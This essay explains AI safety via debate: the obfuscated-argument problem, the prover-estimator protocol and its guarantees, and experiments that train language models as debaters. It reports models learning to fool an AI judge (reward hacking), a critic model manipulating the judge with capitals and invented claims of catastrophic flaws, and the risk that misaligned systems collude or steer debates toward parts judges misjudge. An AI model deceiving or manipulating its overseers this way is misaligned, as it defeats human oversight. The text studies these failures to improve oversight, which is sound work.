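Barnes and Christiano doubt that prime numbers would cause much trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They were more worried by debates they ran between people about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, including one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string. The debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true anyway, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. In a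 version that uses formal logic, two rounds of this turn one false claim into four claims, exactly one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one.

The honest arguments in these debates were also long, and a mistake in any of many steps could undermine them. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

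### How the protocol works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give B an easier job. B no longer has to find the mistake, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They call A the prover and B the estimator. In the version they revised in July 2026, the judge sets a number ρ, which limits how sensitive an argument may be to small errors, and the debate goes as follows:

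1. A says whether the main claim is true, and B gives the probability that it is. A computer draws "true" or "false" using B's probability, and A earns a small opening payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. A says whether B's probability is too low, too high or about right. A also splits the claim into parts, with an agreed rule for combining them, such as "true if most of the parts are true".
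3. B gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the parts. The computer draws one combination, and the rule turns it into a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false) for the claim.
4. If A said "too low", it earns the result minus B's earlier probability. If A said "too high", it earns B's earlier probability minus the result. If A said "about right", it earns nothing.
5. A picks one part, and the process repeats from step 2 with that part as the claim and with payments ρ times as large.
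6. When a part is simple enough for a person to judge, human judgement supplies the result and the debate ends.

B loses whatever A gains. In the middle rounds, the rewards depend on whether B's probabilities for the parts are consistent with the probability it gave for the whole. A gains only if it correctly predicts the direction of B's error.

### A debate in two rounds

Suppose the judge will accept the claim that a drug works if more than half of 12 studies are sound and support the claim. Eight meet both conditions, so the claim is true. The judge sets ρ at 4. The first round is worth up to 4 times the opening payment, and the final round up to 16 times.

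A honestly says that the drug works. If B is honest too, it gives the claim a probability of 1, A earns the opening payment of 1, and nobody earns anything afterwards.

Suppose B says 0.4. A earns the opening payment only 40 per cent of the time. A calls 0.4 too low and lists the 12 studies, and B has two ways to continue. It can keep up the lie by dividing the eight good studies into four pairs and giving each pair a 0.15 chance of both being wrong, with never more than one pair wrong at once. If any pair is wrong, only six of the 12 studies support the claim, which isn't a majority, so the claim is true exactly 40 per cent of the time. B has been consistent, and A earns nothing on average in the first round. But B has now given each good study a probability of 0.85. A picks one and says "too low", a person confirms that the study is sound, and A earns 16 × 0.15 = 2.4.

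B can instead start telling the truth and give all eight studies a probability of 1. The majority claim is then certain, which contradicts B's 0.4, and A earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 one round sooner.

| Average payment to A | B is honest | B says 0.4 and hides the error | B says 0.4 and then tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First round | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Final round | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
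| Total | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

B saves 0.6 on the opening payment but loses 2.4 later, whichever way it continues. The payments must grow each round so that one late correction outweighs everything B gained earlier.

B can now defeat the obfuscated argument about the prime number without knowing where the factor is. B says that the number has no chance of being prime, so A gets no opening reward for claiming that it is. B then gives each of the ten claims ("no factor in this range") a probability of 0.9 and says that exactly one of them is false. These probabilities are consistent, so A gains nothing in the first round. A can only guess which range contains the factor. If it says that 0.9 is "too low" for a range, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero.

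### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose A can split the claim *d* times before a person judges a part. The first half of the theorem concerns an honest prover that can answer every part correctly and whose argument stays within the limit set by ρ. Whatever B does, and however much computing power it has, this prover's average payment is at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1).

In the drug example, *d* is 1 and this comes to 1/16, which is the opening payment.

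The second half covers every prover, honest or not. For any strategy A might adopt, there is an estimator that holds A's average payment below

P(A's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that can be as small as the judge likes if B is large enough. A prover that is right on 80 per cent of questions can therefore earn at most 80 per cent of the honest payment, plus η. This half holds even if A's argument breaks the limit on sensitivity and neither system can answer its parts.

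Together, the two halves give A a reason to be right. Suppose A commits to a strategy and B then finds the best response to it. Suppose also that honest arguments fail each of the two conditions on at most 1 per cent of questions, and that η and any remaining departure from best play are each below 1 per cent of the honest payment. Then A will be wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of questions.

The estimator can be very expensive. If A splits each claim into *q* parts and the question is *n* bits long, the size of B is at most proportional to

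*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²,

and B may consult A at every step of its calculation. Each additional part multiplies this by a little more than eight, so twelve parts cost over six billion times as much as two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the number of parts as a small constant.

The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions. The reward in any one debate depends partly on luck, so it is useful for training A and B, but the judge can't use it to determine for certain who is right about this drug.

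### Probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth

The second half of the theorem relies on a property called outcome indistinguishability. Suppose B gives a probability to each of 1,000 claims. Make one list of the true answers and another of answers drawn at random from B's probabilities. B's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if no test that A could run, even knowing what B said, gives noticeably different results on the two lists. Formally, for every test *f* in a certain class,

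|average of *f* on the true answers − average of *f* on the drawn answers| < δ.

If A could profit by challenging B's probabilities, A's payments would be such a test. So if B passes every test, it loses almost nothing to A after the opening payment.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists by repeatedly correcting a bad one, which at first gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some test distinguishes its probabilities from the truth by δ or more, they shift the probabilities in the direction the test indicates, then look for another test. A standard result about this procedure, online gradient descent, limits the number of corrections to 9 × 2^*q*/δ², which is 1,800 for a single yes-or-no claim and a δ of 0.1. The limit grows exponentially with *q* because *q* parts have 2^*q* possible combinations of answers, and B needs a probability for each.

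Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the judge has to rely on ordinary training to find one, with no guarantee that it will.

Such an estimator gives the judge a probability that reflects everything A can work out, but nothing more. In the earlier example of two perfectly calibrated systems, B gave all 100 claims a probability of 0.4, while A gave 0.7 to 40 of them and 0.2 to the other 60. If a person judged the claims directly, B would lose money, because A would say "too low" about the 40 and "too high" about the 60, and earn 0.24 per claim on average. To stop the losses, B would have to change its probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2. But if A couldn't tell the two groups apart either, B could keep saying 0.4, even if a third system could tell them apart.

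The bound is weak for small groups of claims. If δ is 0.01, B's average error can be as large as 0.1 within a group that makes up a tenth of all claims. For a group that makes up a hundredth of all claims or less, such as a single dispute, the bound rules out nothing.

A never states its own probability in the debate. If A believes 0.7 and B says 0.4, A only says "too low". On a claim that a person can judge, A then gains 0.6 if the claim is true and loses 0.4 if it is false. A's average gain is 0.3 if the correct probability is 0.7, and zero if it is 0.4. The judge learns which way A disagrees, but not by how much, and has to rely on training to have made B's probability accurate.

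### Stability, and the true arguments that fail without it

The limit that ρ places on honest arguments is called stability. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its parts change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρε, even when the errors are correlated. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that ρ is 4 for a majority vote in which two-thirds of the published papers support a claim. The vote over 12 drug studies has the same share of support, so its ρ is also 4. The eight supporting studies form four separate pairs, and the majority is lost if both studies in any pair are wrong. B can therefore spread a large error about the drug over the four pairs and be only a quarter as wrong about each study.

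A closer vote is much less stable. Li and colleagues describe a claim that 50 of 99 papers support. One wrong paper reverses the result, so ρ is 50. Suppose the judge has set the payments for a ρ of 4. B can say that the claim is certainly false because exactly one of the 50 papers is wrong, and give each paper a probability of 0.98 of being right. In the units used above, an honest A then earns 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 instead of 1. A prover who is right on only 32 per cent of questions could average the same amount, so the judge has no reason to trust A's answer, even though it is true. With one more split of the same kind, the payment falls to 0.026.

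Any argument whose steps must all hold has the same weakness. In the case of the seven steps towards a share filing, B can put a little doubt on each, and ρ is 7. The problem is worse for long mathematical proofs. The judge could raise ρ to match, but the protocol would then lose its advantage. A judge who lets B choose parts at random needs about *q*^*d* debates before B is likely to hit a single hidden flaw, compared with about ρ^*d* for the prover-estimator protocol. For three levels of twelve studies, with a ρ of 4, that is 1,728 debates against 64. When every step must hold, ρ equals *q*, so the protocol needs as many debates as random choice does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the systems prove mathematical claims in a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

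The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. The theorem required ρ to be below 1, so that the conclusion would always be more certain than the least certain part. A majority vote can meet this requirement when B's doubts about the parts are independent, but B is free to correlate them. Suppose three pieces of evidence support a claim and B gives each a probability of 0.9. If B's doubts are independent, the majority holds with a probability of 0.972, so an error of 0.1 in each part shrinks to 0.028 in the conclusion. But B can instead say that there is a 0.15 chance that exactly two of the three are wrong, with each pair equally likely. Each piece still has a probability of 0.9, but the error in the conclusion is now 0.15, half as large again as the error in each part.

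The first version limited B's errors in the probability of each part given the answers before it, which excludes this kind of correlated doubt. The revised version uses the overall probability of each part and lets B correlate its doubts in any way. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change, because B can always put all its doubt on one set of parts that would overturn the conclusion. With three pieces of agreeing evidence, ρ is 1.5.

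Evidence of this kind makes an argument stable, and A has to have it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post presenting the first version, proposed getting stability from a vote over many independent pieces of evidence. The protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent, and the post leaves open whether a human judge could tell.

### Barnes's reservations

In the comments on that post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Barnes called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and said the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post, where the difficulty was telling a long, honest argument from an obfuscated one. A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated is safe from dishonest provers, but also rejects the honest arguments it most needs.

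Geoffrey Irving agreed, and hoped to run more debates with human participants and to collect questions designed to provoke obfuscation. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and experiments that test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin.

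Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the UK AI Security Institute, was less ready to concede the point. Pfau thought the new result should considerably change the minds of people who had not realised that obfuscation threatened only the honest prover's ability to win. Pfau also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that a small estimator might exist in theory but be useless in practice. Barnes replied that the problem had always been about honest arguments.

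It is hard to say how many true claims have stable arguments. Barnes thought it was easy to find some that don't, and gave the example of translating a language without any examples of translated text. A system may learn to translate the language well but have no compact argument that its translation is right. Barnes also acknowledged that such cases might be rare, and that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better by using several independent lines of evidence.

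Another reader asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving answered that the proof needs some form of "B knows what A knows". For that, the two models must be similar, and B must be able to see A's reasoning or the context A works from. If A is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects it to have arguments that B can't defend against. This matters for the dispute between 0.7 and 0.4, because a judge usually faces two systems that know different things.

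Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating cheerful claims as probable. Because A chooses the parts, it could steer every debate towards claims that people misjudge. Irving agreed that this could defeat the protocol and called it a big issue.

### Letting the estimator object to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, have since found a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. A splits the claim into parts and says which are true. B then either picks one part to debate further or shows that A's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case A loses. B doesn't need to give any probabilities.

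In the drug example, A says that eight of the 12 studies support the drug. If the drug doesn't have a majority, at least two of those eight must be wrong, so B has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrong one at random. For other ways of combining parts, B can calculate how often to pick each part, and its chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. With three levels and a ρ of 4, B has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a dishonest A in each debate, and a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once in about 293 debates.

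This protocol works for each question separately, not just on average. Each system does best by being honest whatever the other does, so B doesn't have to adapt to a particular A. But an honest prover whose best argument is 50 papers out of 99 still loses. Li and colleagues also show that the protocol can't be made much more efficient, because any protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions needs at least on the order of ρ^*d* questions to find a flaw.

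In exchange for this simplicity, the judge gives up B's probability estimates. The protocol shows whether a claim is true, which settles a dispute about a fixed fact, such as whether a program has a flaw. But it doesn't give a probability to a judge who has to act before the debates are finished.

### Training language models to play the game

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same small Llama model, with one billion parameters in the main runs and three or eight billion in others. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided the final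 part by majority vote.

They trained the estimator with the Brier score and the prover by reinforcement learning. They updated the estimator at every step but the prover only at every fifth, because the theory assumes that the estimator responds to a settled prover. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's stayed almost flat. The larger models did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 steps.

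A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover was meant to split a claim into parts, but the parts it produced had little to do with the claim. The estimator gave every part a probability near 0.5, although it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The theorem assumes an estimator with well-calibrated probabilities, a prover that can exploit any errors in them and a reliable judge at the end, and Guan and Hou had none of these. They conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that research on overseeing AI should focus on what systems can learn.

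Guan and Hou go further and call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence can't establish this. They themselves list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also describe agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much. None of the debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol is meant to solve. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, restricting the kinds of parts the prover may use, and testing obfuscated arguments only once both systems learn reliably.

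A later experiment at Google DeepMind had more success with ordinary debate, in which B criticises A's answer and gives no probabilities. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes models trained to solve competition mathematics problems, with another language model as judge. When A trained with the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and fell because it had learned to fool the judge. With B as a critic, accuracy rose higher and levelled off. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the best accuracy from training on the judge's verdicts alone and the best from training on the correct answers.

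B also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that A's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of B's visible criticism, because accuracy collapsed in early trials without a limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from B, since they keep only A's first answer once training is over. A judge deciding whether to believe A's 0.7 or B's 0.4 can't accept it as easily. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge.
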